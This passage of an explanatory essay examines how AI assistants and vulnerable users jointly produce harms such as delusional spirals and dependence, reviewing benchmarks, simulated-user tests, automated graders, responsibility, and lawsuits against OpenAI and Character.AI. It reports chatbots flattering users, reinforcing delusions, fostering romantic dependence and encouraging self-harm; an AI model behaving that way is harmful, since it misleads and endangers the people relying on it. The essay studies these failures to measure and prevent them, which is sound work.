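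| Jointly created negative value | The harm occurs only if nobody checks | A candid model helps some users far more than others | Benefits and losses can grow together |
| Misalignment in the conversation | Harm is likelier if the user can't see the assistant's limits | Replacing the model helps more at the start than in the third week | Help that people prefer now makes them less able to manage later |
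| Distributed thinking | The error does more damage to people who rely on the assistant as a memory | The belief weakens without the assistant and its records | A change to the product can itself do harm |

The faulty-model description is clearly the best one for the invented precedent, because we can tell that a case doesn't exist without knowing anything about the person who asked for it. Osler recounts two real examples. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York attorney used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief containing fabricated citations. In April 2025, a law firm working for Anthropic used Claude to format citations, and Claude introduced errors. The idea of co-destruction draws attention to the fact that somebody also failed to check, but we can see that without a theory of value.

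With belief spirals, the descriptions make conflicting predictions, so an experiment could help decide between them. Researchers could give candid assistants to some people and sycophantic ones to others, and compare the results for more and less susceptible users. If candour helped both groups about equally, the faulty-model description would be enough. If it made little difference to the susceptible group, the vulnerability account would be more plausible. If it helped that group much more, the result would support the joint description. The experiments with ordinary people and the hospital cases suggest that both sides matter, but they don't show how large the interaction is.

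The faulty-model description works worst for growing dependence. The trial by Zhao and colleagues suggested that an assistant can displace conversations with relatives just by answering practical questions. We could still say that the assistant should have told the man to ring his daughter, but most people who want to know how to prune a rose would find that irritating.

Otto depends on his notebook and is better off with it, but Osler's account draws attention to what happens when a company changes a tool that someone thinks with, for example by putting a chatbot's memory behind a paywall. Nielsen and Osler mention users who grieved after an update changed their AI companions. Such an update could improve the model by every ordinary measure and still harm the people who depended on the old one.

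## Can tests of the model alone reveal joint harms?

Tests of the model alone can reveal tendencies that contribute to joint harms, such as sycophancy. But to show that a harm is joint, researchers have to vary both the user and the assistant and let each respond to the other, which few tests do.

In a standard test, or benchmark, researchers send a model a fixed set of prompts, score each reply and average the scores. No user reads the replies, so they can't affect what a user writes next. Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives the results of one well-known collection of these tests, which checks, among other things, whether models refuse dangerous requests. GPT-5 averaged 0.98 out of 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.97, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick both averaged 0.91.

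### Forty harmless replies

An assistant can pass a test like this on every reply and still do harm over a long conversation. Suppose each reply to Nadia supports her suspicion slightly more than the facts justify, and multiplies her odds of being right by 1.1. If she starts at 10%, the first reply takes her to 10.9%, which hardly anyone would notice. Even when she is near 50% and easiest to move, a reply adds only about 2.4 percentage points. But after forty replies, her odds are

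$$\frac{1}{9} \times 1.1^{40} \approx 5.03, \qquad \frac{5.03}{1 + 5.03} \approx 83\%$$

A test that flagged any reply adding more than five points would pass all forty.

The assistant in this example behaves the same way throughout. Real assistants may also change as a conversation goes on. A test that starts a new conversation for each prompt can't detect such changes.

### Four levels of evidence

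Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that any claim about alignment should say what level of evidence supports it. They distinguish four levels:

- model: what training has done to the model
- response: the replies it gives to fixed prompts
- interaction: how it behaves over many turns with a user
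- deployment: how the whole product behaves in its real setting

They write deployed behaviour as $B = f(M, S, C)$, where $M$ is the model, $S$ is everything built around it (instructions, memory, tools and interface) and $C$ is the setting, including the users. For example, two medical assistants might run on the same model, but one answers immediately while the other has to ask about allergies and current medicines first. Testing the model alone could not reveal this difference.

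Two trained coders scored sixteen existing benchmarks on eight features of interaction, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured). The features include clarifying vague requests, remembering earlier turns, and correcting misunderstandings. The coders agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). None of the benchmarks measured whether an assistant helps users check its answers, and only one measured, even partially, whether users can steer how the assistant reaches them. WildBench draws its tasks from over a million logs of real conversations, but it still scores only a single reply to each task.

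In a second study, the researchers gave three models fifteen requests under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. One set told the model to help the user verify its answer. On vague requests, this raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for verification support from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, but GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four sets of instructions. An addition to a product that works well with one model can therefore have no effect with another.

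The main argument is convincing, but I would qualify one part of it. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that evidence from a lower level sets an upper bound on what we can claim at a higher one. Their own medical example suggests otherwise, since the added questions made the product safer than the bare model. The eight features also don't include whether the user ends up worse off. An assistant could score well on two of them by remembering all of Nadia's incidents and perfectly sharing her understanding of them, even if she ended up worse off.

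### Testing with a simulated user

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person's part so that an assistant can be tested over many turns. Paech, in *Spiral-Bench*, describes a typical procedure:

1. Write a profile. Spiral-Bench's user is a trusting, highly suggestible "seeker". A profile of Nadia might say that she has missed a promotion and wants to know why her manager left her out.
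2. Write a scenario, such as a conspiracy theory the user has just come across, and an opening message.
3. Let the two models talk. One reads the profile and the conversation so far and writes the user's next message, then the assistant replies.
4. Have a third model grade the transcript. It marks risky behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and protective behaviour, such as pushing back, and rates how strong each instance is.
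5. Combine the ratings, ideally turn by turn as well as overall.

The turn-by-turn scores matter because two assistants with the same average can behave differently over a conversation. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 Spiral-Bench conversations of 20 turns each. In the ChatGPT app, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall. But ChatGPT-4o's suggestions peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. A user in a spiral presumably needs outside help most in the later turns.

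Many tests described as multi-turn use user messages written in advance. This makes comparisons fairer because every assistant receives the same messages. But the messages stay the same even when the assistant's replies would have persuaded a real user, so these tests measure only how the assistant responds to the user.

### The MIT simulations

The largest of these scripted tests is *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025). It started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had apparently contributed to addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide. GPT-5 wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, 2,160 scenarios in all. It then wrote the user's side of each conversation, following clinical models of how the condition develops.

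The researchers sent these messages to four models, one at a time, producing 157,054 exchanges. They used GPT-5-mini to classify whether each reply made further harm more or less likely.

| Model | Replies that made harm less likely (average across conditions) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.8% |
| Sao10K Euryale, popular for role-play | 25.8% |

Early signs of trouble were harder to handle than an obvious crisis. GPT-5's replies helped 76.4% of the time at the first stage of a condition and 93.0% at the fourth. An assistant tested only on explicit crises may therefore look safer than it is for someone whose problems are just beginning.

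Archiwaranguprok and colleagues showed the grader a description of the scenario and the latest exchange, but not the rest of the conversation, so that earlier replies wouldn't influence the grade. As a result, their test would probably miss the forty harmless replies, even though it uses long conversations. The description also included how the scenario was expected to end, which may have made ambiguous replies look worse. GPT-5 wrote the test and ranked first in it, and a smaller model from the same family graded the replies.

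Wong reports in *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* that Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, presented the work as a first step while better data and good studies of people are lacking.

### How recent models score

Early tests of delusion reinforcement found large differences between models. In the first Spiral-Bench results, GPT-5 scored 87 for safety and DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4 (The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*). *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), which introduced the psychosis-bench test, found that every model it examined tended to perpetuate delusions.

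In a newer test, *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations from the Stanford chat logs of delusional spirals, most of them with GPT-4o. They took 589 passages from 18 of the 19 people and gave each tested model the conversation up to one of the user's messages. They graded the model's reply, discarded it, and returned to the original transcript for the next message.

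| Replies | Delusional behaviour | Relationship behaviour, such as romance | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% |

GPT-5.4 was much better than the original chatbots, but the table exaggerates the improvement. The researchers had chosen passages in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any new attempt would look better. Even GPT-4o looked better, so the fall from its 50.3% to GPT-5.4's 15.6% is a fairer measure of progress. Newer and larger models weren't always safer. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviour in 27.0% of replies, twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

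Replaying a spiral tests whether an assistant can get out of one already under way. GPT-5.4 might never have written the earlier replies it was given as its own, so the scores don't measure how often it would start a spiral.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) measured how soon an assistant detects that something is wrong. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a user who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep and gradually becomes psychotic. Four psychology students rated the replies.

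| Assistant | First suggested a mental health problem | Days it advised stepping away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

GPT-5.1 Instant recognised the problem fairly early but went on presenting itself as the user's helper, so noticing a crisis and responding well to it are evidently separate skills. A faster response isn't always better. The researchers consider Claude Haiku 4.5's response premature, and a model that treated every tired, worried person as ill would score very well for speed on this script. To detect such a model, a test also needs a user who is only tired and worried.

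Most of these tests vary the assistant but use only vulnerable users, so they can't show an interaction effect. Their results would fill only the row for susceptible users in the invented table from the first section. The simulations by Weilnhammer and colleagues are unusual in varying both the assistant and the user.

### Does a longer conversation make an assistant more sycophantic?

Longer conversations seem to make some kinds of bad behaviour more common. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the passages they replayed, the assistant failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%.

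Part of such an increase could be imitation, since a longer transcript contains more bad replies to copy. After adjusting for how often the behaviour had already occurred, the researchers still found that 100 extra messages raised relationship behaviour by about 6 percentage points and delusional behaviour by about 4. They found no clear effect on sycophancy. Long conversations may weaken an assistant's resistance to a shared story more than they increase its flattery.

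A short memory profile can increase sycophancy more than a long chat history does. Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made several models much more agreeable. When they gave the models the full two weeks of chat history instead, sycophancy rose by only 12 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2 for Claude Sonnet 4, far less than with the profiles. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may have caused much of their effect.

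The increase did not depend significantly on the user's gender or politics, or on how well the model understood their personality. With 38 participants, the study could have missed a difference, but the increase looks more like a general tendency of the assistant than a result of pairing it with particular users. When the models explained political issues, they reflected a user's views more closely only if they had inferred those views correctly, so that effect depends on both the user and the model.

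*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses invented users to separate two possible causes: an assistant might adapt to the particular person, or it might become more agreeable whenever a conversation feels personal. The paper varies whether the profile matches the user and whether the earlier conversation is personal or analytical.

Memory also creates new ways to be sycophantic. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants agree with users about things the users never told them. If Nadia wrote "as I told you in March, he shouted at me", an assistant with no such record might confirm it, and its answer would then seem to support her account of something that may not have happened.

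Yet the main tests of delusion reinforcement leave out memory. DelusionEval doesn't include it, and Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats so that one conversation wouldn't affect the next. These tests may therefore understate how much assistants with memory reinforce delusions.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

In one conversation run by Kirgis and colleagues, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, typing to ChatGPT the whole time. The researchers use this example to show that ChatGPT has no grasp of reality, since it responded encouragingly throughout. But the simulated user also kept talking when most people would have stopped.

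*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that simulated users often lose track of their goals in long conversations, which is where joint harms develop. It also cites research in which assistants performed significantly worse at their tasks when the simulated users were more realistic. If the same is true of emotional conversations, current tests make assistants look better than they are. But Spiral-Bench's simulated user is much more suggestible than most people, which would have the opposite effect on assistants' results.

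One remedy is to base simulated users on real people. *AI Psychosis* (2026) builds them from individuals' past Reddit posts, so that they share those people's concerns and way of writing, then tracks delusion-related language as they talk to three models. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) offers a framework for evaluating simulated users in multi-turn conversations. But even a simulated user that imitated Nadia's messages perfectly would have no life outside the conversation, so researchers could not observe it withdrawing from a friend, as she did when she stopped going to lunch. They can observe a transcript becoming more paranoid, but they have to infer what would have happened to a person.

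### Do automated graders agree with clinicians?

Automated graders agree reasonably well with people, even though people don't agree very well with each other. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the two human graders' ratings of individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, and each grader's ratings were closer to GPT-5's than to the other person's. GPT-5's ratings may have been something like an average opinion. The study's main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used.

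How well raters agree also depends on what they are judging. In the study by Sterna and colleagues, four raters agreed well on whether an assistant had recognised a mental health problem (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed poorly on how much emotional support it gave (0.35), and at first hardly at all on whether it had told the user to stop chatting and seek help (0.17). The researchers had to define that last item more strictly and code it again.

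None of these graders was a clinician, although a clinical psychologist wrote the criteria that Sterna's raters used. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) aims to fill this gap for replies to people with psychosis. It warns that a language model may fail to recognise a delusion when someone describes it indirectly, such as through coded references to persecution. A language model grader could miss the same delusion, and the assistant would then pass the test.

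### Do the scores predict harm?

Nobody has shown that assistants that score better on these tests harm fewer people. Moore and colleagues warn that a good score on their test is not evidence that a model is clinically safe.

The tests may not even measure the product people use. Researchers usually test through an API, a connection that lets software send messages to a model directly. Kirgis and colleagues had people copy messages into the ChatGPT app by hand instead. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the app, but ChatGPT-5 was somewhat worse in the app, so we can't assume that the app is always safer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* says that the company runs its evaluations without system-level safeguards, to make sure that the model's underlying behaviour is good enough. This is sensible, since safeguards can fail, but a product also has features, such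 as memory, that may make its behaviour worse.

Scores also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, the API version of ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good on these scenarios. By October, the same version showed far more good than bad.

A company could find out by running the experiment proposed for belief spirals in the previous section. It would use two versions of an assistant that score differently on a benchmark, and ask users about their beliefs, sleep and friendships after a few months. The results would also provide the first real numbers for the table, which currently uses invented ones.

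### What fixed prompts are good for

Defenders of fixed-prompt tests argue that these tests are cheap and repeatable and allow fair comparisons between companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that comparability is important, but say the field too often puts it ahead of measuring the right thing. They suggest standardising the instructions and tools around the model so that tests of interaction are comparable too.

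I think the defenders have a stronger case than this exchange suggests. If an assistant's behaviour can reverse in two months, somebody has to test it after every update, and nobody will copy dozens of long conversations into an app each time. Fixed prompts also reveal part of an assistant's disposition. An assistant that praises a terrible plan in its first reply is unlikely to become more candid by the fortieth. OpenAI might have caught the flattering GPT-4o update with a simple launch test for sycophancy.

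Even so, the test has to measure the right behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.91 on the Stanford safety tests but showed delusional behaviour in 64.1% of its replies in DelusionEval. Conversation length isn't the only reason for this contrast, because the Stanford tests weren't designed to measure delusion reinforcement. A sycophancy test can also reward the wrong behaviour if it measures only resistance to pressure, because a model could do well by never admitting a mistake. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) examines both whether models resist pressure and whether they accept valid corrections, and finds that a model's willingness to change its answer doesn't show that it does so for good reasons.

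A fixed prompt can also be long. DelusionEval uses long, real conversations as fixed prompts, and a company can run it again whenever the model changes. It can detect an assistant that gets worse as a conversation grows, but not forty small nudges that change the user's mind, because the user's messages are already written.

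## Who is responsible when both sides contributed?

Even a test that showed a harm to be joint would not settle who is responsible for it, because "responsible" has at least four senses:

- causal contribution: would the harm have been less likely if this party had acted differently or been in a different state?
- moral blame: did they do something wrong that they knew enough, and were well enough, to avoid?
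- legal liability: can a court make them pay for it?
- duty to prevent: who should act now so that it doesn't happen again?

The man in Østergaard's case report, who came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement, helped cause his own delusions. He used ChatGPT heavily for eight weeks, brought his ideas to it and was falling ill. Most people writing a thesis with the same assistant would not have become delusional. But he had no personal or family history of mental illness to warn him, and mania tends to remove the judgement that might have made him stop, so I can't see anything to blame him for. Now that he has had one episode, he has a modest duty to help prevent a second by telling somebody if he starts sleeping badly.

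Nadia's case is less clear. Her friend had told her she was reading too much into things, but she accused her manager anyway, without checking. We might blame her a little for the letter but not for feeling hurt about the promotion, even though the hurt may have contributed just as much to the harm.

### Does "joint" mean "partly your fault"?

One objection to the idea of joint harm is that it shifts blame onto users. "Both sides contributed" sounds as if they are equally responsible, yet the users involved are often ill, lonely or very young. The term "co-destruction" is worse because it seems to make the user a co-destroyer. Companies also have an obvious motive to describe harm this way.

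Calling a harm joint is a claim about probabilities, and the interaction effect in the hypothetical table would be the same whether the company had been careful or reckless. But people will hear an accusation however the term is defined, so it is better to check whether the two sides were in a similar position, which they usually were not.

| | User | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows their own life but sees only their own conversations | Can look for patterns across millions of conversations |
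| Control | Can stop or ask someone else, if well enough to see the need | Can change the assistant for everyone |
| Design power | Can write instructions or pick a personality | Chooses the training, memory, default tone and safeguards |
| Profit | Gets help or comfort, and may pay for it | Gains when people keep using the product |

The difference in knowledge matters most for belief spirals. In the earlier calculation, Nadia's only error was misjudging how often the assistant would have agreed with her if she were wrong. The company can measure that rate by testing the assistant with thousands of mistaken users, but Nadia can't because she sees only its replies to her. After OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, it noticed the problem over a weekend and could reverse the update for everyone.

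Profit seems less important to me. A bakery isn't to blame for every harm its cakes cause just because it sells them. Profit matters mainly because it gives a company a motive to tolerate a fault that keeps people coming back.

The user sometimes has the advantage. Nadia had knowledge of her office that the assistant lacked. The person in the Stanford logs kept restoring a chatbot's personality despite its safeguards and so had also taken over some of its design, but may not have been thinking clearly by then.

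Because of these differences, companies should bear most of the duty to prevent joint harms, and most of the blame when they could have foreseen the harm and did little about it. Evidence that some users are especially susceptible strengthens this conclusion, because a company that knows one user in a hundred is susceptible has more reason to be careful than one that believes all its users are robust.

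### Treating users only as victims

Nadia's manager received a false accusation, and Nadia owes the manager an apology. There is therefore also a danger in blaming the assistant entirely, because that treats Nadia as someone who can't owe anybody an apology, which isn't very kind to her.

It can also lead to paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. A housebound man may know that his companion is software that flatters him and still prefer it to spending the evening alone. People with psychiatric diagnoses have particular reason to worry about this, since others have often made decisions for them. If a rule required assistants to give only a helpline number to anyone who mentions depression, those people would lose the ordinary help that everyone else receives.

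I find this persuasive as an argument against restricting what adults may do, but much less so as a defence of sycophancy. Nadia thought she was getting a second opinion, so she didn't choose flattery, and a more candid assistant would have given her more control over her decision. The argument is also weaker for a fifteen-year-old, or for someone in a manic episode who will want something different when it ends.

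### What role did the AI play?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that surveyed Character.AI users, tried to describe the AI's part more precisely. Their paper, *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, appeared at the human–computer interaction conference CHI in 2025. They analysed 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users of the companion app Replika posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. Two researchers read a sample of 2,000 excerpts and developed 13 categories of harmful behaviour from it, and GPT-4o then classified the rest.

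About 29% of the excerpts contained harmful behaviour. People post the conversations they find striking, so this is not the rate in ordinary use. The researchers sorted the behaviour into six groups: harassment and violence (34%), "relational transgression" such as manipulation or dismissing someone's feelings (26%), false information (19%), verbal abuse and hate (9%), encouraging self-harm or substance abuse (7%), and privacy violations (4%).

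They then assigned the AI one of four roles, depending on who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the AI took part.

| | AI takes part directly | AI encourages or allows it |
|---|---|---|
| AI starts it | Perpetrator: it tells a user "You're a failure" | Instigator: it brings up smoking and calls it cool |
| User starts it | Facilitator: a user wants to drink too much and it offers to help | Enabler: a user praises Heinrich Himmler and it agrees |

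Zhang and colleagues regard harm as something the user and AI construct together, and the roles help show how. Nadia's assistant was mostly an enabler of her suspicion, and became a facilitator when it drafted the letter. But it had also prompted four of her five incidents by asking for more. Who started it depends on which message we count as the first, and a user who shares a screenshot has already made that choice by cropping it.

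Who started it is also a poor guide to blame, although the researchers included it partly because starting an action affects how people assign accountability for it. When a user confides suicidal thoughts and the chatbot responds with enthusiasm, the user counts as the initiator of the harmful behaviour and the AI as only an enabler. The AI would count as a perpetrator for an unprovoked insult, which is far less serious. The scheme also has no role for the company, although software can't feel guilty, pay damages or redesign itself.

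### When people blame the user

For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts, first about language models in general and then about seven invented conversations in which an AI behaved badly. In one, the AI told someone who needed a confidence boost that people might find them exhausting. In another, it locked a worker out of everything except work for 48 hours.

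In all seven scenarios, some participants blamed the human user. They said users should understand what an AI can't do, should write clearer prompts, or should have switched to another model. One said, "You can always just walk away." Several thought anyone who typed personal information into a chatbot should expect the company to use it. Others blamed the programmer, reasoning that whatever the system did must have come from whoever built it. Participants blamed users and programmers least when the AI gave absurd advice about writing a paper, which many attributed to the AI being broken.

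The participants often blamed users who seemed to have had a chance to recognise the problem and leave. Similarly, customers in Castillo's experiments blamed the company more when they had no alternative to its chatbot. By this standard, many people in belief spirals deserve little blame, because nothing seemed wrong to them at the time. But someone reading the transcript afterwards knows how it ended and may think the user should have known too.

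Banks's study doesn't show how people would judge such a case, because most of the invented AIs were rude, disobedient or deceitful, and none harmed its user by agreeing too much. The sample was also small and leaned liberal, and one person did all the analysis.

### What a court has to decide

American courts are now dealing with these questions, mostly through product liability law, which lets people claim compensation for injuries from defective products. Under strict liability, a maker may have to pay even if it was careful, if the product was defective and the defect caused the injury. Under negligence, the injured person has to show that the maker failed to take reasonable care.

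Lawyers distinguish three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect affects individual items, such as a jar with glass in it. A design defect affects every item, such as a ladder that tips over too easily. The third kind is the lack of an adequate warning. Sycophancy would be a design defect, if it is a defect at all, since the company trains it into the model that everyone uses.

Makers also have to allow for foreseeable misuse. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective. In California, where most of the cases against OpenAI are pending, misuse is a complete defence only if it was too extraordinary for the maker to have reasonably foreseen and counts as the sole cause of the harm.

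If the user was careless in a more ordinary way, courts can apply comparative fault. A jury that values a loss at $1 million and assigns 20% of the fault to the user will award $800,000. Some states award nothing to people who bear more than half the fault. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the California Supreme Court extended comparative fault to strict liability. A crash had thrown a driver out of a car with an allegedly defective door latch, and General Motors offered evidence that he had been drinking and wasn't wearing his seat belt. The court held that a driver's own fault could reduce the award without cancelling it.

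Comparative fault has to add up to 100%, while the causal shares in the invented table added up to 188%. The totals can differ because a jury divides fault rather than causation. It can assign no fault to a blameless user even if the harm wouldn't have happened to anybody else. Courts also judge children by what a reasonably careful child of the same age would do.

Under a related principle, the eggshell skull rule, people who wrongfully injure someone must pay for the full injury even if the victim was unusually fragile. The rule applies only once a wrong has been established, so it doesn't show that an assistant is defective just because it harmed one very susceptible person.

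### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian student, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

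The parents allege that Adam started by asking ChatGPT for help with homework and later discussed his mental health and suicidal thoughts with it. ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm. The counts of mentions don't measure each side's share of responsibility, because ChatGPT presumably wrote much more than Adam did, and a reply urging him to call a suicide helpline would also count as a mention.

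OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer of November 2025, it argued that if the harm had a cause at all, that cause was wholly or partly his own misuse of ChatGPT, including unauthorised and unforeseeable use (Guardian, reproduced by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). According to the filing, ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and he had told it that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI also says that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context (*Our approach to mental health-related litigation*, 2025).

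These are separate arguments. The one about his earlier suicidal thoughts is about causation, since those thoughts might have led to his death without ChatGPT. But they can't show that ChatGPT made no difference, because if the harm was joint, we would expect him to have been vulnerable before he began using it.

The claim of misuse comes closer to blaming the user, which is what people who object to "joint" language fear. I doubt that calling the use unforeseeable will be convincing. If ChatGPT referred him to help over 100 times, as OpenAI says, the company had foreseen that people would talk to ChatGPT about suicide and had trained it to respond. The referrals are better evidence that OpenAI took some care, and they may help it against the negligence claim. According to The Decoder, the family answers that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite concerns about its flattery and safety.

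No court has ruled on who is right. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge combined *Raine* with eleven other cases so that one judge could manage them all (Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). OpenAI supported this and the Raine family opposed it. By 1 December 2026, the group had 33 lawsuits and was before Judge Ethan Schulman (Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)).

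Another plaintiff, Allan Brooks, came to believe that he had made a mathematical discovery. The petition to combine the cases alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT with features that foster dependency: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, a push for more turns of conversation, and constant availability. Most of these features, though, allegedly cause harm only over many exchanges with a user. The plaintiffs are in effect claiming that a design defect can cause a joint harm.

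Focal News reports that OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. If courts agree, the families would have to prove carelessness, because strict product liability generally doesn't apply to services. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), some courts avoid deciding whether the whole system is a product and instead ask whether a particular feature, such as a default setting or a safeguard, works like something product law already covers.

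### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed the case that went furthest on this question. She sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had formed a romantic relationship with one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed, but the parties settled before the court decided whether those claims were true.

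Lawyers describe the ruling differently. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats it as a decision that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq says the question remained open. They may disagree because the order allowed claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Either way, the court was deciding whether the lawsuit could continue, and nobody had yet had to prove that the design caused the boy's death.

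### When the user harms someone else

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, including a belief that his mother was spying on him. In April 2026, a federal court allowed his estate's lawsuit to continue on procedural grounds unrelated to fault (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The lawsuit by his mother's estate is in the California group.

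He therefore appears as a victim in one lawsuit and as his mother's killer in the other. A jury could reduce any award to his estate because of what he did. His mother contributed nothing to the conversations, so there is no comparable reason to reduce an award to her estate, although OpenAI could still argue that he, not the company, was to blame.

OpenAI is making this kind of argument in asking a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman, and OpenAI says it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

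Courts can impose a duty to prevent harm before deciding who is to blame. In April 2026, a woman told a California court that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). Unlike the woman, OpenAI was able to block the account, and the order didn't require a finding that the company had done anything wrong.

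*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The suits mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Because these claims focus on what OpenAI told the public, they should depend less on how any one user behaved. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

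### Joint causes and unequal duties

Under existing law, a harm can have several causes, and comparative fault takes users' carelessness into account. But most of the duties fall on the maker, which has to design for predictable mistakes, warn about dangers and expect some customers to be vulnerable. This is roughly the division that the differences in knowledge, control and design power would justify. Whether it applies to AI assistants is still undecided. The nearest precedents come from social media, where courts in New Mexico and California returned verdicts in March 2026 holding companies liable for harm to minors (Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026)).

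Proving causation may be the hardest part. In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm, and some American courts accept a doubling of risk as a rough guide. In the invented table from the first section, a candid assistant would have prevented 90% of the harms that susceptible users suffer with a sycophantic one, well over half. For ordinary users, the figure is exactly 50%, so they would narrowly fail to prove causation from these rates alone.

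If the real figures are similar, a user's history of vulnerability could make it easier to show that the assistant caused the harm. Lawyers in the current cases have no such rates to cite, so they have to rely on transcripts, expert witnesses and the companies' internal documents.

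## Where should alignment interventions sit?

Developers, users and legislators can interrupt a joint harm at five places.

| Place | What changes | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | How the model tends to reply to everyone | The developer |
| Live conversation | What the assistant does once an exchange is going badly | The company that runs the product |
| Interface | Memory, time limits, reminders and how human the assistant seems | The same company, and sometimes the user or a parent |
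| User | What people expect, notice and ask for | Users, with help from friends, teachers and doctors |
| Outside rules | What companies have to do | Legislators, regulators and courts |

Changing either the user's situation or the assistant can prevent a joint harm. Which change is better depends on how much harm each prevents and what other effects each has.

### A million users

In the invented table from the first section, the risk with a sycophantic assistant was 2 in 10,000 for ordinary users and 100 in 10,000 for susceptible ones. With a candid assistant, the risks were 1 and 10 in 10,000. Suppose a million people use the sycophantic assistant and 2% of them are susceptible. The company could make the assistant candid, or somebody could run a programme of warnings and support that brings half of the susceptible users down to ordinary risk.

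| | Harms to users at ordinary risk | Harms to users still susceptible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 980,000 × 2/10,000 = 196 | 20,000 × 100/10,000 = 200 | 396 |
| Candid assistant | 980,000 × 1/10,000 = 98 | 20,000 × 10/10,000 = 20 | 118 |
| User programme | 990,000 × 2/10,000 = 198 | 10,000 × 100/10,000 = 100 | 298 |
| Both | 990,000 × 1/10,000 = 99 | 10,000 × 10/10,000 = 10 | 109 |

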